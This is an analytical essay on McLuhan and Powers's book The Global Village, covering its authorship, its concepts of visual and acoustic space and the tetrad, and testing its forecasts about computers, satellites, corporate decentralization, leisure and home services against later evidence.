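# McLuhan and Powers's The Global Village (1989) on computers, satellites and the worldwide network

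## The book, its two authors and the ideas it starts from

*The Global Village: Transformations in World Life and Media in the 21st Century* is a book about the social effects of computers, communications satellites and other electronic media. Marshall McLuhan (1911–1980), the Canadian literary scholar who became the most famous media theorist of the 1960s, wrote it with his friend Bruce R. Powers. Oxford University Press published it in 1989, more than eight years after McLuhan's death.

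McLuhan studied English literature at the University of Manitoba and at Cambridge, and taught for most of his career at St. Michael's College in the University of Toronto. He made his name with *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), about how printing changed European habits of mind, and *Understanding Media* (1964), which argued that "the medium is the message". By this he meant that a technology matters chiefly for how it changes the scale, speed and pattern of social life, whatever content it carries. Powers was an associate professor of English and communication studies at Niagara University, according to the author note that the bookseller Hugendubel reproduces.

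The title reuses a phrase McLuhan had used for decades. Chrystall's *After the Global Village* traces the image to a 1950s essay, in which McLuhan wrote that instant communication had turned the planet from a vast imperial network into a village. McLuhan told an interviewer that "the global village absolutely insures maximal disagreement on all points," though many readers took the image for a promise of harmony. Chrystall argues that by the later 1960s McLuhan had largely moved on to other images, among them a "global theatre" with satellites as its stage arch.

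### Who wrote what, and when

Kirkus Reviews' notice of *The Global Village* reports that McLuhan's collaboration with Powers grew out of research at the Centre for Culture and Technology, the small institute McLuhan led at the University of Toronto from 1964. Gordon's authorized biography, *Marshall McLuhan* (1997), places the collaboration slightly later than 1970 to 1975, when McLuhan was working with his son Eric on a companion book, *Laws of Media*. That would mean the joint work with Powers began around the mid-1970s.

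Its end is easier to date, because on 26 September 1979 McLuhan collapsed at the Centre with a massive stroke. He could still think, follow a conversation and sing hymns at Mass, but he never recovered the ability to start a sentence of his own. The university closed the Centre on 30 June 1980. Gordon lists nine projects then under way, and several closely match the subjects of *The Global Village*: the laws of media, visual and acoustic space, and the hemispheres of the brain. McLuhan died in his sleep on 31 December 1980.

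"Ma Bell Minus the Nantucket Gam", an article by McLuhan and Powers, appeared in the *Journal of Communication* in 1981. Kuhns (2026), *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, which the McLuhan estate publishes, includes an extract from it about high-speed data transmission by computer. McLuhan and Powers expected this technology to make people lose their private identities and to draw everyone into playing roles. Both ideas are central to the 1989 book, whose index also has long entries for AT&T and the Bell telephone companies, so Powers did not invent this part of the argument in the late 1980s. The article is imperfect evidence for McLuhan's own wording, though, because it appeared after his death, as the book did.

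It is harder to say how much Powers added afterwards. Gordon credits him with seeing the book through the press, which can mean anything from correcting proofs to writing whole passages. Any detail in the text from after 1980 must be his, and most of what dates from the fifteen months before that probably is too. When Eric McLuhan redrafted pages of *Laws of Media* after the stroke, he read them aloud to his father, who could at least react to them, but Powers could not consult McLuhan about anything he wrote or revised after 1980. The rest of the text cannot be clearly divided between the two men, so it is safest to credit the book's forecasts to both.

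Parts of the book are written as a dialogue between McLuhan and Powers, probably because McLuhan worked by talking. Gordon describes him holding a session with his son Eric from the next room because Eric had a cold and McLuhan feared the germs. McLuhan also believed that debate packages knowledge for display, while dialogue organizes ignorance for discovery. If the printed exchanges are based on real conversations, those took place before McLuhan's stroke. But Powers decided the final wording, so a line printed under McLuhan's name in 1989 is weaker evidence of what he said than a letter or a recorded interview.

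The book's exact publication date is unclear, as one Kirkus Reviews listing gives 1 April 1989 and another gives 1 June. A paperback followed in December 1992.

### The plan of the book

The main text runs to fewer than 180 pages, in four parts. The first and longest, "Explorations in Visual and Acoustic Space", sets out the theory in six chapters. The second covers the worldwide effects of what McLuhan and Powers call "video-related technologies", a loose term that includes computers, satellites, cable television, videotex and electronic banking. Two of its three chapters have "Global Robotism" in their titles, one on its satisfactions and the other on its dissatisfactions. The third part is a single chapter on Canada as a "counter-environment" to the United States, a place from which Americans' surroundings are easier to notice. The book ends with a glossary of tetrads.

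### Visual space and acoustic space

McLuhan and Powers base nearly everything on a contrast between two ways of organizing experience. The first, which they call visual space, is linear and quantitative. Things follow one another, each in its place, and an observer takes them in from a fixed point of view. McLuhan held that the phonetic alphabet gave this habit its power in the West and that print strengthened it. A reader's eye moves from left to right and from top to bottom, and McLuhan thought this routine carried over to almost every other kind of thinking.

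Acoustic space is simultaneous and many-centred. Sound reaches a listener from all sides at once, and the listener grasps it as a pattern before picking out any part. The idea came from E. A. Bott, a psychologist at the University of Toronto. McLuhan learned of it from a colleague in the interdisciplinary seminar he ran there in the 1950s. In a letter that Gordon quotes, McLuhan described acoustic space as a space "whose centre is everywhere and whose margins are nowhere". He associated it with societies that live by speech and also with electronic media, because these deliver information from everywhere at once.

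Visual space and acoustic space describe ways of taking in information, whichever sense is used. Someone who takes numbered notes on a lecture is working in visual space, while someone who glances over a wall of screens for an overall impression is closer to acoustic space.

The book also ties visual space to the left hemisphere of the brain and acoustic space to the right. Its index lists Joseph Bogen and Phillip Vogel, surgeons who treated severe epilepsy by cutting the connection between the hemispheres. Their operations showed that the two sides can work differently, but no surgical result could establish the book's broader claim that whole civilizations lean on one side or the other, with the West on the left and "Oriental" culture on the right. The contrast between sequence and pattern doesn't depend on the anatomy and is more useful without it.

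McLuhan and Powers were uneasy about separating the two kinds of perception too sharply. *3 types of space* (2022), a McLuhan's New Sciences blog post that collects extracts with page numbers, includes their admission on page 48 that they had "undoubtedly given a false impression". They explain that an ordinary brain reconciles the two kinds of perception all the time. On page 62 they add that the hemispheres still interact to some extent, however strongly a culture favours one of them. They describe the two spaces as both incommensurable and complementary in the same sentence.

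McLuhan and Powers call the boundary where the two meet the "resonant interval", and their example is the first flight to the moon. People expected pictures of craters, but the picture everyone remembers shows the earth. Viewers felt they were in both places: "We were on earth and the moon simultaneously." In their account, the real event took place in the gap between the earth and the moon.

McLuhan and Powers think the violence with which the two mind-sets meet is new in their own time. Electronic communication has the mind-sets "slamming into each other at the speed of light", in a phrase that Kirkus Reviews quotes. People whose schools, offices and laws are organized around handling one thing at a time now receive everything at once. The blurb on the Portobello Bookshop's page for *The Global Village* also describes a "dramatic collision of viewpoints".

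### Angelism and robotism

Each kind of space has a human type to go with it, and the names invite misreading.

Angelism is the type that belongs to visual space. In Christian tradition an angel is an intellect with no body, and McLuhan and Powers use "angelism" to mean the detached, abstract thinking of someone who stands outside what he observes. Plato is their main example and has a chapter to himself. The index entry for "discarnatism" refers readers to "angelism", but the terms mean different things. Angelism is a habit of thought that McLuhan linked to the alphabet. He called people "discarnate" when they are present to others only as electronic information, as a caller is on the telephone, and he blamed this condition on electric media.

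Robotism is the book's name for the way of life that goes with acoustic space. People who live this way think as members of a group and move between roles, with little attachment to a private self. The term does not refer to machines taking over. A robot in this sense is a person who performs a part smoothly because no inner observer interrupts. McLuhan and Powers take their examples from human conduct, not from devices. The index lists Karel Čapek, the Czech playwright who introduced the word "robot", on page 67, along with conscience and Ruth Benedict, an American anthropologist known for her study of Japan. Oral societies and Japanese culture are listed on the surrounding pages.

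The ninth chapter is titled "Angels to Robots", the direction in which McLuhan and Powers thought the West was moving. They saw both gains and losses in this change. Readers who expect these chapters to forecast automation will misjudge nearly every passage that uses the word "robot".

### The tetrad

The authors' instrument for studying particular technologies is the tetrad, a set of four questions that can be put to any human artefact:

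- What does it enhance?
- What does it make obsolete?
- What does it retrieve that had earlier fallen out of use?
- What does it reverse into when pushed to its limit?

The first two go together as action and reaction. In Gordon's example, the car replaced the horse and also did away with stables, blacksmiths and hitching posts. Retrieval brings back something that was displaced at least two technologies ago. Reversal, which McLuhan also called the flip, means that a thing used to an extreme takes on the opposite of its original character. For example, a car gives its driver privacy, but when enough people drive, they end up together in a traffic jam.

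McLuhan first published the scheme as an article in *Technology and Culture* in January 1975, and again in the journal *et cetera* in June 1977. He and Eric McLuhan gave it a full treatment in *Laws of Media: The New Science*, which the University of Toronto Press published in 1988, a year before *The Global Village*. The book was partly a defence against the British writer Jonathan Miller, who had charged that McLuhan's work lacked any scientific basis. Gordon reads the subtitle, which echoes Francis Bacon and Giambattista Vico, as an answer to Miller. The McLuhans challenged readers to find a fifth law, or a medium to which fewer than four apply. The scheme is hard to refute this way because its questions are so open that an ingenious person can nearly always supply four answers.

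McLuhan insisted that the tetrad's four effects are simultaneous, although Kirkus Reviews describes the tetrad as "four stages" through which an invention passes on the way to its final result. He and Powers set out the effects side by side to make people notice surroundings that they normally overlook. They borrowed the terms "figure" and "ground" from the psychology of perception. For example, the car is a figure, and the highways, filling stations, motels and suburbs around it are the ground. On page 9, in the extract that McLuhan's New Sciences gives, they write that the tetrad is chiefly useful because it "raises the hidden ground to visibility".

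This conflicts somewhat with the fourth question, because "when pushed to its limit" sounds like something that happens later. The two ideas are consistent if a technology has a tendency to reverse from the start and heavy use makes that tendency visible. Critics later disagreed about whether such a tendency can be identified in advance.

Cash makes a good first case. The table sets it beside a simpler tetrad, for wine, that Gordon uses to teach the method.

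| Question | Wine | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Enhances | grape juice, through fermentation | speed and ease of exchange |
| Makes obsolete | common flavours | barter |
| Retrieves | ritual observance | the potlatch |
| Reverses into | vinegar | the credit card |

The first answer for cash is the usual reason for having money, and the last is the one that Kirkus Reviews singles out from the book. The index suggests the middle two, barter and the potlatch, since it lists cash and barter under one heading and the potlatch on some of the same pages. The potlatch is a ceremonial feast among peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast, at which a host gains standing by giving away or destroying wealth. Cash revives something like it because money in hand is easy to spend for show. This is the loosest of the four answers, and another analyst might have picked a different earlier practice.

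In the reversal, cash becomes credit. Cash settles a debt on the spot, and the seller need not know or trust the buyer. As payments multiply and speed up, moving notes and coins becomes a nuisance, and a record of who owes what can replace them. Nothing then changes hands, settlement comes later, and the transaction depends on who the buyer is. McLuhan had already joked that money is the poor man's credit card. The reversal can happen while cash is still in use, as in a shop that takes both banknotes and cards.

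## What the book says about computers, satellites and the global network

### The computer tetrad

When cash reverses into credit, a machine has to keep the accounts. McLuhan and Powers ask their four questions about that machine, the computer, on page 103, in a passage that Kuhns gives. The computer enhances logical, sequential calculation by raising it to the speed of light. It makes mechanical step-by-step processes obsolete and dissolves hierarchy. It retrieves the ancient Pythagorean doctrine that "numbers are all". Pushed to its limit, it reverses into simultaneous pattern recognition, so a machine built on the habits of visual space moves into acoustic space.

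The enhancement is hard to dispute, although "the speed of light" overstates how fast a computer calculates. Signals in a circuit travel at a good fraction of that speed, but each step of a calculation has to wait for the one before it. The passage also has an obscure phrase about reducing numbers to "body count by touch", probably a play on "digital", since a digit is a finger. The book's glossary repeats the tetrad with small changes, which the Polish philosopher Jan Kłos sets out in *Tetrada, czyli czteroelementowy wzorzec przemian kulturowych* ("The tetrad, or the four-part pattern of cultural change", 2013). In the glossary, counting by touch moves to the answer about retrieval, and the computer bypasses human logic as well as mechanical processes.

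An insurance office shows how speed could lead to obsolescence. In the 1950s, one clerk opened a claim, another checked the policy, a third worked out the sum and a fourth typed the cheque. A computer can do all this in one run, so nobody needs to arrange desks or people in that order. Hierarchy weakens for a related reason. Supervisors spent much of their time passing information up and instructions down, and staff who can open the file themselves need supervisors less. McLuhan had applied the same idea to world politics in a 1961 essay that Kuhns quotes, writing that once everyone has information at the same moment, Cuba and Laos are as much centres as London or Moscow.

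The argument about hierarchy is the weaker of the two, and the book's forecast that companies must decentralize depends on it. A shared file flattens an organization only if everyone is allowed to open it. A head office that can watch each branch's sales by the minute has gained power over its branches. Step-by-step work has not disappeared either, since computers now do far more of it than any office ever did.

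The Pythagoreans found that strings whose lengths are in simple ratios sound good together, and they concluded that number underlies everything. A computer stores letters, photographs and songs as numbers, which gives the old doctrine a kind of practical truth. But retrieval is supposed to bring back something that fell out of use, and physicists since Galileo have always treated mathematics as the language of nature. The occult side of the doctrine, the belief that particular numbers have powers of their own, did lapse. The passage does mention "the Pythagorean occult", but it is hard to see why faster calculation should revive that belief.

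The reversal matters most to the book's larger argument. A sequence that runs fast enough looks simultaneous. A weather forecast requires an enormous number of small calculations, but the forecaster sees a map and looks for the storm. Marshall McLuhan had described how people respond to this kind of speed in *The Medium is the Massage* (1967). In the passage that Kuhns reprints, new information replaces the old so quickly that people stop classifying it and look for patterns.

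This is a fair account of what happens to the person at the screen, but the machine hasn't reversed into anything. It is still calculating, and if it stopped there would be no map. "Simultaneous" here means only that the steps go by too fast for anyone to notice. McLuhan and Powers treat a change in what the user attends to as a change in the computer's character, and they give no separate reason to think the second follows from the first.

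They also believed that the four answers to any tetrad form ratios. One ratio, given on page 8 in another extract from Kuhns, is that retrieval is to enhancement as obsolescence is to reversal. The computer fits this fairly well. Fast calculation revives faith in number, much as the end of step-by-step procedure makes room for pattern recognition. But the same page also gives a second ratio, in which retrieval is to obsolescence as enhancement is to reversal. For the computer, this would mean that faith in number is to office routine as calculation is to pattern recognition, and it is hard to say what would make that true or false.

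McLuhan did not settle on one tetrad for the computer. A different one appears forty pages later in the same book, in an extract from Kuhns, and Marshall and Eric McLuhan's *Laws of Media* gives a third.

| Question | *The Global Village*, p. 103 | *The Global Village*, p. 143 | *Laws of Media*, pp. 188–189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhances | speed of sequential calculation | retrieval of information | speed of calculation and retrieval |
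| Makes obsolete | mechanical step-by-step processes; hierarchy | mass library organization | sequence, approximation, perception, the present |
| Retrieves | "numbers are all" | the individual's encyclopedic function | perfect memory, total and exact |
| Reverses into | simultaneous pattern recognition | a private line to tailored, saleable data | anarchy, through an overlay of bureaucracy |

Some of the difference arises because page 143 covers the computer as a tool for research and communication, while page 103 covers computers in general. Still, the three reversals are different predictions. The one on page 143 is the least famous and the most concrete. It comes close to describing paid databases and personalized news feeds, but the method gave readers in 1989 no reason to prefer it to the others.

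### World consciousness and picture-like text

On page 103, McLuhan and Powers call the computer the first component of a hybrid of technologies that will move people "toward a world consciousness". They did not expect the computer to do this alone. On page 87, in an extract from Kuhns, they write that media acting together can change consciousness enough to create "whole new universes of psychic meaning".

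The idea was nearly thirty years old by 1989. In 1962 McLuhan wrote that the whole globe was becoming a single computer, in a passage that Kuhns reprints. He compared it to the "noosphere", the layer of thought that the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined forming around the earth. McLuhan gave his reasoning two years later in *Understanding Media*. Tools had extended the body, and electric media had extended the nervous system around the planet. In the final phase, technology would simulate consciousness, and all of society would share in the process of knowing.

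*The Global Village* also makes an argument about speed, which Kłos quotes from page 94. Older extensions of the body ran at different speeds and conflicted with one another, as when the stagecoach competed with the railway and television with radio. The computer moves information at slightly less than the speed of light, and McLuhan and Powers thought this could end thousands of years of human fragmentation. On the next page, they imagine that twenty-first-century nations, if separate nations still exist, will be painfully aware of one another's triumphs and wounds.

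The comparison with a nervous system is circular because it depends on the assumption that a network unites people as nerves unite an animal. An animal feels pain in its foot as its own, but people connected by a network may be indifferent to each other or at war. Kłos, who makes a similar objection, accepts that the media bombard everyone with reports, but he calls it a great exaggeration to say that people participate in events merely because a global network includes them. He adds that shared values held the original village together, and that faster communication cannot supply them.

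McLuhan did not think a shared mind would be peaceful. In *The Gutenberg Galaxy* he warned, in lines Kuhns includes, that as the senses go outside us "Big Brother goes inside", and he expected "panic terrors" unless people understood what was happening to them.

McLuhan and Powers make a more modest claim about text. Also on page 103, in an extract from Kuhns, they say that the computer turns alphabetic text into "multi-level signs and aphorisms", like hieroglyphics. They were thinking of teletext, which broadcast pages of text to television sets, and videotex, which usually sent them down a telephone line. Each page held so few words that a viewer could take it in almost at a glance. They argue, much as they do about calculation, that a line of letters becomes a single shape.

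Desktop icons and emoji support this to some extent, as do memes, which compress an attitude into a picture and a caption. But computers have also produced more ordinary prose, in emails, web pages and messages, than any earlier technology, and people still read it in sequence. The comparison with hieroglyphics is also shaky, since many Egyptian signs stood for sounds and readers took them in order.

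### A ring around the Earth

McLuhan's thinking about satellites began with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The blog post *What was McLuhan up to?*, from McLuhan's New Sciences, collects his main statements on the subject. In 1968 he wrote that satellites put the planet "inside a man-made environment". By 1971 he had put this more strongly: "The earth has become the content of a human artifact."

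McLuhan used "content" in a special sense. He held that the content of any medium is an older medium, as a novel can be the content of a film. Before the first satellite was launched in 1957, everything people made lay inside nature. A satellite circles the earth from outside, so in McLuhan's view nature now lay inside something people had made. He thought that people notice a medium's content but overlook the medium, and that they treat the content as material to arrange. He concluded that the earth would become something to look at, manage and "program", much as a director runs a theatre.

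The weak point is the word "inside". Sputnik was a metal ball less than sixty centimetres across, and it did not enclose the earth by orbiting it. Pictures from orbit helped people see the planet as one object, and weather satellites made it easier to monitor, but neither gave anyone control over it. McLuhan had also reached much the same conclusion before any satellites existed. The blog quotes a 1954 article in which he says that power technology had already abolished nature "in the old sense". In 1961, according to Kuhns, he dated the global village to the telegraph, more than a hundred years earlier. Satellites at most illustrated a change that he thought was already well under way.

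The blogger doubts that McLuhan meant all this as history. McLuhan may have been using an image to describe a new science in which every object comes with the observer's bias attached, and may also have been trying to jolt readers into seeing that such a science was possible. In a 1971 letter cited in the post, he compared his writings to surrealist canvases and said that calling them theories missed his satirical intent. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether the earth is literally inside anything. But *The Global Village* has "the 21st Century" in its subtitle and makes claims about what satellites do to people that readers can fairly check.

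In a 1970 article that Kuhns quotes, McLuhan said that satellites would change the patterns of people's daily lives even if it never occurred to them that satellites existed. This statement has held up well. Telephone networks, banks and power grids now set their clocks by GPS satellites, and few of their customers know it. McLuhan also spoke of "total changes" in how people see themselves and their bodies, which is much harder to check because, on his account, the people affected need not notice anything.

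McLuhan was also inconsistent about what a satellite extends. In 1968 he described it as an extension of the planet, as clothing is an extension of the skin. In *Understanding Media* he had called the Telstar satellites, which carried the first live television across the Atlantic, extensions of our nervous system. In the same passage, quoted on a University of Birmingham blog, he admits that "we are quite in the dark" about Telstar's political implications.

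*Laws of Media*, the companion book to *The Global Village*, contains a full tetrad for the satellite. According to adamwriteseverything's blog post *They wanna see me on my satellite. Get it right. Here tonight* (2015), the satellite enhances the planet, makes Nature obsolete, retrieves ecology and reverses into implosion, as signals that cross the globe almost instantly shrink it to the size of a house. The first two effects match what McLuhan wrote in 1968. The other two rest on the blogger's paraphrase, which mixes McLuhan's ideas with the blogger's own philosophy. *The Global Village* may treat the satellite differently, since the two books' tetrads for the computer differ greatly.

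### Why the user loses a body

The book's starkest sentence about satellites is on page 117, in an extract from Kuhns: "The satellite turns the user into discarnate information." McLuhan had worked out this idea in letters from the 1970s, which Chrystall quotes. Most of them are about the telephone, and they suggest that the satellite only extends an effect that phone calls already have.

The argument starts from McLuhan's idea that on electric media "the sender is sent", as he told J. E. Skinner in January 1978. A caller reaches the person at the other end as a voice without a body, even though the caller seems to stay at home and only send a message. McLuhan thought that after decades of this, people had grown used to putting an abstract image in place of their physical selves. In an April 1979 letter to the writer and politician Clare Boothe Luce, he compared their state to that of the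 Cheshire cat.

McLuhan also applied this idea to morality. He was a Catholic, and in Catholic teaching natural law is the part of morality that people can work out by reasoning about human nature. Because human beings have bodies, they have needs, limits and a place among other people. Someone who lives as an image has none of these to reason from. McLuhan therefore told Skinner that discarnate man "has no relation to Natural law", and so has no private identity or natural morality. In July 1978 he wrote to Edward Wakin that such people would have to look to "supernatural law" for coherence and meaning, and he may have thought this was a reason for the religious revivals of the time.

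In a June 1972 letter to a priest, Father Shook, McLuhan described another way people lose their private identity. When information moves at electric speed, he wrote, the audience goes to Peking and back along with the broadcaster, and everybody becomes involved in everybody else. Four months earlier, satellites had carried live television of President Nixon's visit to China. In his view, private identity depends on some distance from other people, and electric media remove that distance.

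The moral argument confuses being heard without a body with not having one. A telephone doesn't transmit the caller's body to the listener, but the caller still has a body, gets hungry, has an address and can be arrested for making threats. McLuhan would have needed to show that people who spend much of their time as voices or images stop thinking of themselves as having bodies, and the letters assert this without evidence. The argument in the letter to Shook is stronger because it depends only on the observation that constant contact leaves people less room to be separate.

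The Global Village gives the idea a more practical form when it discusses computers. On page 94, in a passage that Kłos translates, it describes "electronic man" as wearing his brain outside his skull and his nervous system on his skin, and compares him to a spider in a trembling web. Institutions treat him as an entry in a data bank, easily forgotten, and he resents it. This point doesn't depend on a theory of natural law, since a bank or government office that decides a case from a file deals with the information and may never meet the person. According to Kuhns, page 83 extends the point to future media in general, which would stretch people's nervous systems in ways that could be bodiless and "totally collective".

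### The network that companies were to run

McLuhan and Powers expected large companies to build and run the network that would carry all this. The index calls them "affiliated corporations" and describes them as the links between video-related technologies. For pages 119 to 129, it lists AT&T, which had run most of the American telephone system for a century, and the computer maker IBM, along with ITT, GTE, MCI, Xerox and Honeywell. It also lists competition for most of the same pages, so McLuhan and Powers probably expected several large rivals rather than a monopoly.

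In Kłos's translation of page 94, such a company would be a horizontally organized "multi-service corporation" that treated information as its wealth and worked out electronically what customers wanted before manufacturing began. For households, a dialogue on page 143 that Kuhns reprints lists ordering groceries and machine parts, home security, specialized news, answering services and paid work at home. The list closely matches what people now do online.

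It was reasonable to guess that companies would run the network, because they were already building such networks. In 1975 IBM, the satellite operator Comsat and the insurer Aetna set up Satellite Business Systems to sell private voice, data and video links to other firms. This probably explains why the index lists both Aetna and IBM on page 123. The news agency Reuters ran a worldwide system that showed currency prices on dealers' screens. Walter Wriston, a former head of Citicorp, wrote in *The Twilight of Sovereignty* (1992) that this and similar services created the first true global money market. Daily currency trading in the United States rose from an estimated $10.3 billion in 1980 to $183.2 billion in 1989. As late as about 1992, the science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer thought a new age was beginning with ISDN, the telephone companies' plan for one digital network to carry every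 kind of signal.

By the time the book appeared, however, AT&T had given up its local telephone companies to settle an antitrust case. Seven regional companies took them over on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance lines and gained the freedom to sell computers, which put it in direct competition with IBM. Neither company won control of a world network. When AT&T agreed in 1998 to buy IBM's global data network for $5 billion, it was one of many carriers of internet traffic.

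The internet had a different origin. On 1 January 1983 ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department, switched to a set of rules called TCP/IP. Under these rules a computer cuts a message into packets and labels each with a numerical address, and any network that agrees to pass packets along can join. The rules are public, and nobody needs a telephone company's permission to offer a new service. The index to *The Global Village* has no entry for ARPANET, packets or the internet. McLuhan and Powers foresaw a worldwide data network and many of its uses, but not the open design that let it spread.

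Undersea cables, rather than satellites, became the main carrier of the worldwide network, and now carry about 99 per cent of international data traffic, by the International Telecommunication Union's estimate. AT&T and its European partners opened the first optical-fibre cable across the Atlantic in December 1988, a few months before *The Global Village* came out. Most communications satellites then flew about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal took roughly a quarter of a second to go up and come down, compared with about three hundredths of a second through the cable. Cables also carried far more traffic. The German media theorist Norbert Bolz was nearly right when he wrote in 1993 that the global village had become "fibreglass reality", in the translation used by the Deutsche Nationalbibliothek's *Electronic Global Village*.

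Private companies own most of this equipment, and Google and Meta have laid their own ocean cables, so the book was partly right about who would build the network. Many people at the time feared that this might concentrate power. *Ch 12 Global cultures*, from Revolutions in Communication, describes a 1980 United Nations report that warned of American and Western European dominance over world communications. The chapter concludes that a more diverse system has since replaced that dominance, but that the hoped-for unity has been hard to achieve.

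The closest match to the company-run network described in The Global Village arrived some thirty years late. SpaceX builds, launches and operates the Starlink satellites and sells connections directly to users. It launched its ten-thousandth Starlink satellite in October 2025, when more than 8,000 were working. Most orbit about 550 kilometres up, so the signal delay is far shorter than with geostationary satellites. Together they surround the Earth much more like a shell than any satellites McLuhan lived to see. In November 2025 Starlink had about 8 million customers, while some six billion people were online. Much of its customers' traffic still came down to a ground station and travelled the rest of the way by fibre.

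## Forecasts about work, money, privacy and identity, and what happened

### Decentralized companies

McLuhan and Powers expected computers to change every company that used them, including those with no part in running a network. On page 103, in an extract from Kuhns, they write that a corporation that needs computers "for communication and record-keeping" will have "no other alternative but to decentralize". They reason from the computer tetrad that a chain of command loses its purpose once everyone can get the same information at the same moment. Few forecasts in the book are this firm. This one would be true if companies that adopted computers regularly moved decisions from headquarters to branches, and from managers to their staff.

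The phrase "communication and record-keeping" joins two uses of computers that may pull in opposite directions. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, argue this from a model of hierarchy. A worker meets many kinds of problem, some common and some rare. The worker learns to solve the common ones and asks a manager about the rest. Learning is costly, but so is asking, because it uses up the manager's time. In a simplified version, it pays to teach the worker one more kind of problem as long as

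a < h × w × f

where a is the cost of learning it, h is the time a manager spends on each question, w is what that time is worth, and f is how often the problem comes up. A database that makes answers easy to look up lowers a, so the worker decides more alone. Email and telephones lower h, so asking becomes cheap and the worker decides less. Bloom and colleagues give the example of nurses, who can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor. Ambassadors have gone the other way. They once settled matters of war and peace themselves, and now take instructions from home.

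To test the model, Bloom and colleagues studied about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. The managers didn't know that anyone was scoring their answers, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firms were doing. A market-research company supplied records of each firm's technology. The researchers used enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which brings a firm's orders, stocks, staffing and finances into one system, as a measure of easier access to information. They used intranets, the private data links between a firm's sites, as a measure of easier communication.

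Plant managers had more authority in firms with ERP and less in firms with intranets. The two effects were almost the same size, at about 0.19 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much firms typically differ), so plant managers in a firm with both would have about as much authority as those in a firm with neither. Bloom and colleagues calculated that a 60 per cent rise in the use of ERP would raise plant managers' authority by 0.038 standard deviations, and the same rise in the use of intranets would lower it by 0.040. They call the ERP effect substantial, because the share of graduates in a firm would have to rise by 38 per cent to match it, but it is small compared with the ordinary differences between firms. The number of computers per worker, the measure closest to the book's claim, had no clear relation to plant managers' authority.

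The intranet result is especially hard to reconcile with McLuhan and Powers's claim that computers create many centres by letting branches deal directly with one another. If that were so, intranets should have strengthened the branches.

Firms that already trusted their local managers might have been keener to buy ERP. Bloom and colleagues therefore used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP company, has its headquarters. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to install ERP, and distance from the town has no other obvious effect on how a firm delegates. For intranets, they used differences in the price of telephone lines between countries. Both methods supported the original findings, though they admit that the statistical link between these measures and the technologies was weaker than they wanted.

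Evidence on newer software weakens the forecast further. The Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor* describes a study by Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian of more than 25,000 American plants in 2010 and 2015. Predictive analytics uses past data to forecast things like demand, staffing needs and defects. Where plants used more of it, headquarters took over more decisions about hiring, pay, prices and investment. Labro attributes this to the data replacing what only the plant manager used to know. Headquarters also chose which data to collect, according to *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, the project's Census Bureau working paper. The study shows an association, and other changes in these firms may have contributed. But it suggests that even good records help the branches only when headquarters can't use them equally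 well.

Companies have also been cutting layers of middle managers, which Quality Digest says the corporate world calls "flattening". This doesn't necessarily end hierarchy, because a company that removes a layer can move its decisions up as easily as down. Quality Digest reports a theoretical model by Mustafa Dogan, Alexandre Jacquillat and Pinar Yildirim that challenges the belief that automation shifts authority to lower-level managers. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) proposes that artificial intelligence could strengthen the centre further as data accumulate there, though the paper is theoretical and has no empirical evidence. McLuhan and Powers's forecast is wrong as worded, because companies had an alternative and many took it.

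### Leisure for workers, politics for the unemployed

McLuhan and Powers write that the computer "will create large amounts of leisure time for the employed" (p. 114, quoted in Kuhns). They probably reasoned that a clerk whose work now takes an hour instead of a day can go home early. But the employer can instead produce more or employ fewer clerks, and the clerk may prefer higher pay to a shorter day.

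Working hours have fallen much more in some countries than in others. The table uses estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which appear in *データブック国際労働比較2026* (2026), a handbook of international labour statistics from the Japanese research institute JILPT.

| Average hours per worker | 1990 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,878 | 1,796 | −82 (4%) |
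| Germany | 1,573 | 1,331 | −242 (15%) |
| Japan | 2,031 | 1,617 | −414 (20%) |

The fall in American hours comes to about an hour and a half a week. The figures include part-time workers, so the average drops when more people work part time, even if full-time hours stay the same. All three countries adopted computers, so computers can't explain why hours fell five times as much in Japan as in the United States. Part of the reason is that Japan began in 1988 to cut its legal standard working week from 48 hours to 40.

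Time diaries, in which people list everything they did the day before, give a more direct measure of leisure. Aguiar and Hurst (2008), in *The Increase in Leisure Inequality*, compared American diaries from 1965, 1985 and 2003–2005. Over the whole period, men gained about five hours of leisure a week and women about three, but almost all the gain came before 1985, when few people had a computer at work. After 1985, men who had not finished high school gained eight hours a week, while male college graduates, who were more likely to work at a computer, lost six.

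Leisure time has changed little since then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time-Use Survey* (2004) reported that Americans aged 15 and over had 5.1 hours of leisure a day in 2003, and its *American Time Use Survey* (2026) reported 5.2 hours in 2025. They spent about half of it watching television in both years. Time spent on games and leisure computing rose from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025, so computers have taken up more of people's free time without noticeably adding to it. "Large amounts" is vague, but on any ordinary reading the forecast was wrong for American workers.

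In the same passage, McLuhan and Powers predict that the computer will give "the unemployed on extended welfare time to participate in electronic politics". People without jobs already have time, so the prediction adds little unless they use it for politics, and the diaries contain little evidence that they do. Aguiar and Hurst found that among men without jobs in 2003 to 2005, the less educated had ten more hours of leisure a week than the better educated, partly because they spent less time on religious and civic activities. Those diaries were kept before most people used social media, so they can't show what happened later.

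The social policy behind the forecast didn't come about either, at least in the United States, where a 1996 law limited most families to five years of federal cash aid. The half of the forecast about "electronic politics" is too loosely defined to score. McLuhan and Powers may have been thinking of systems like QUBE, a cable service in Columbus, Ohio, that let subscribers answer poll questions on a keypad from 1977, but today the phrase would also cover signing an online petition or arguing under a news story.

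### Services and work at home

The book's most accurate forecast is McLuhan's list of home services, given earlier, which runs from grocery orders to paid work. He offers it in the dialogue on page 143, which Kuhns reprints, after Powers asks with some worry whether any use of the computer could create "a new bulwark for the individual".

McLuhan credits the idea to "some researchers", and the British Post Office had already opened a home videotex service, Prestel, in 1979. Printing the forecast in 1989 still took some confidence, because the newspaper company Knight-Ridder had closed Viewtron, its American home videotex service, in 1986 after heavy losses.

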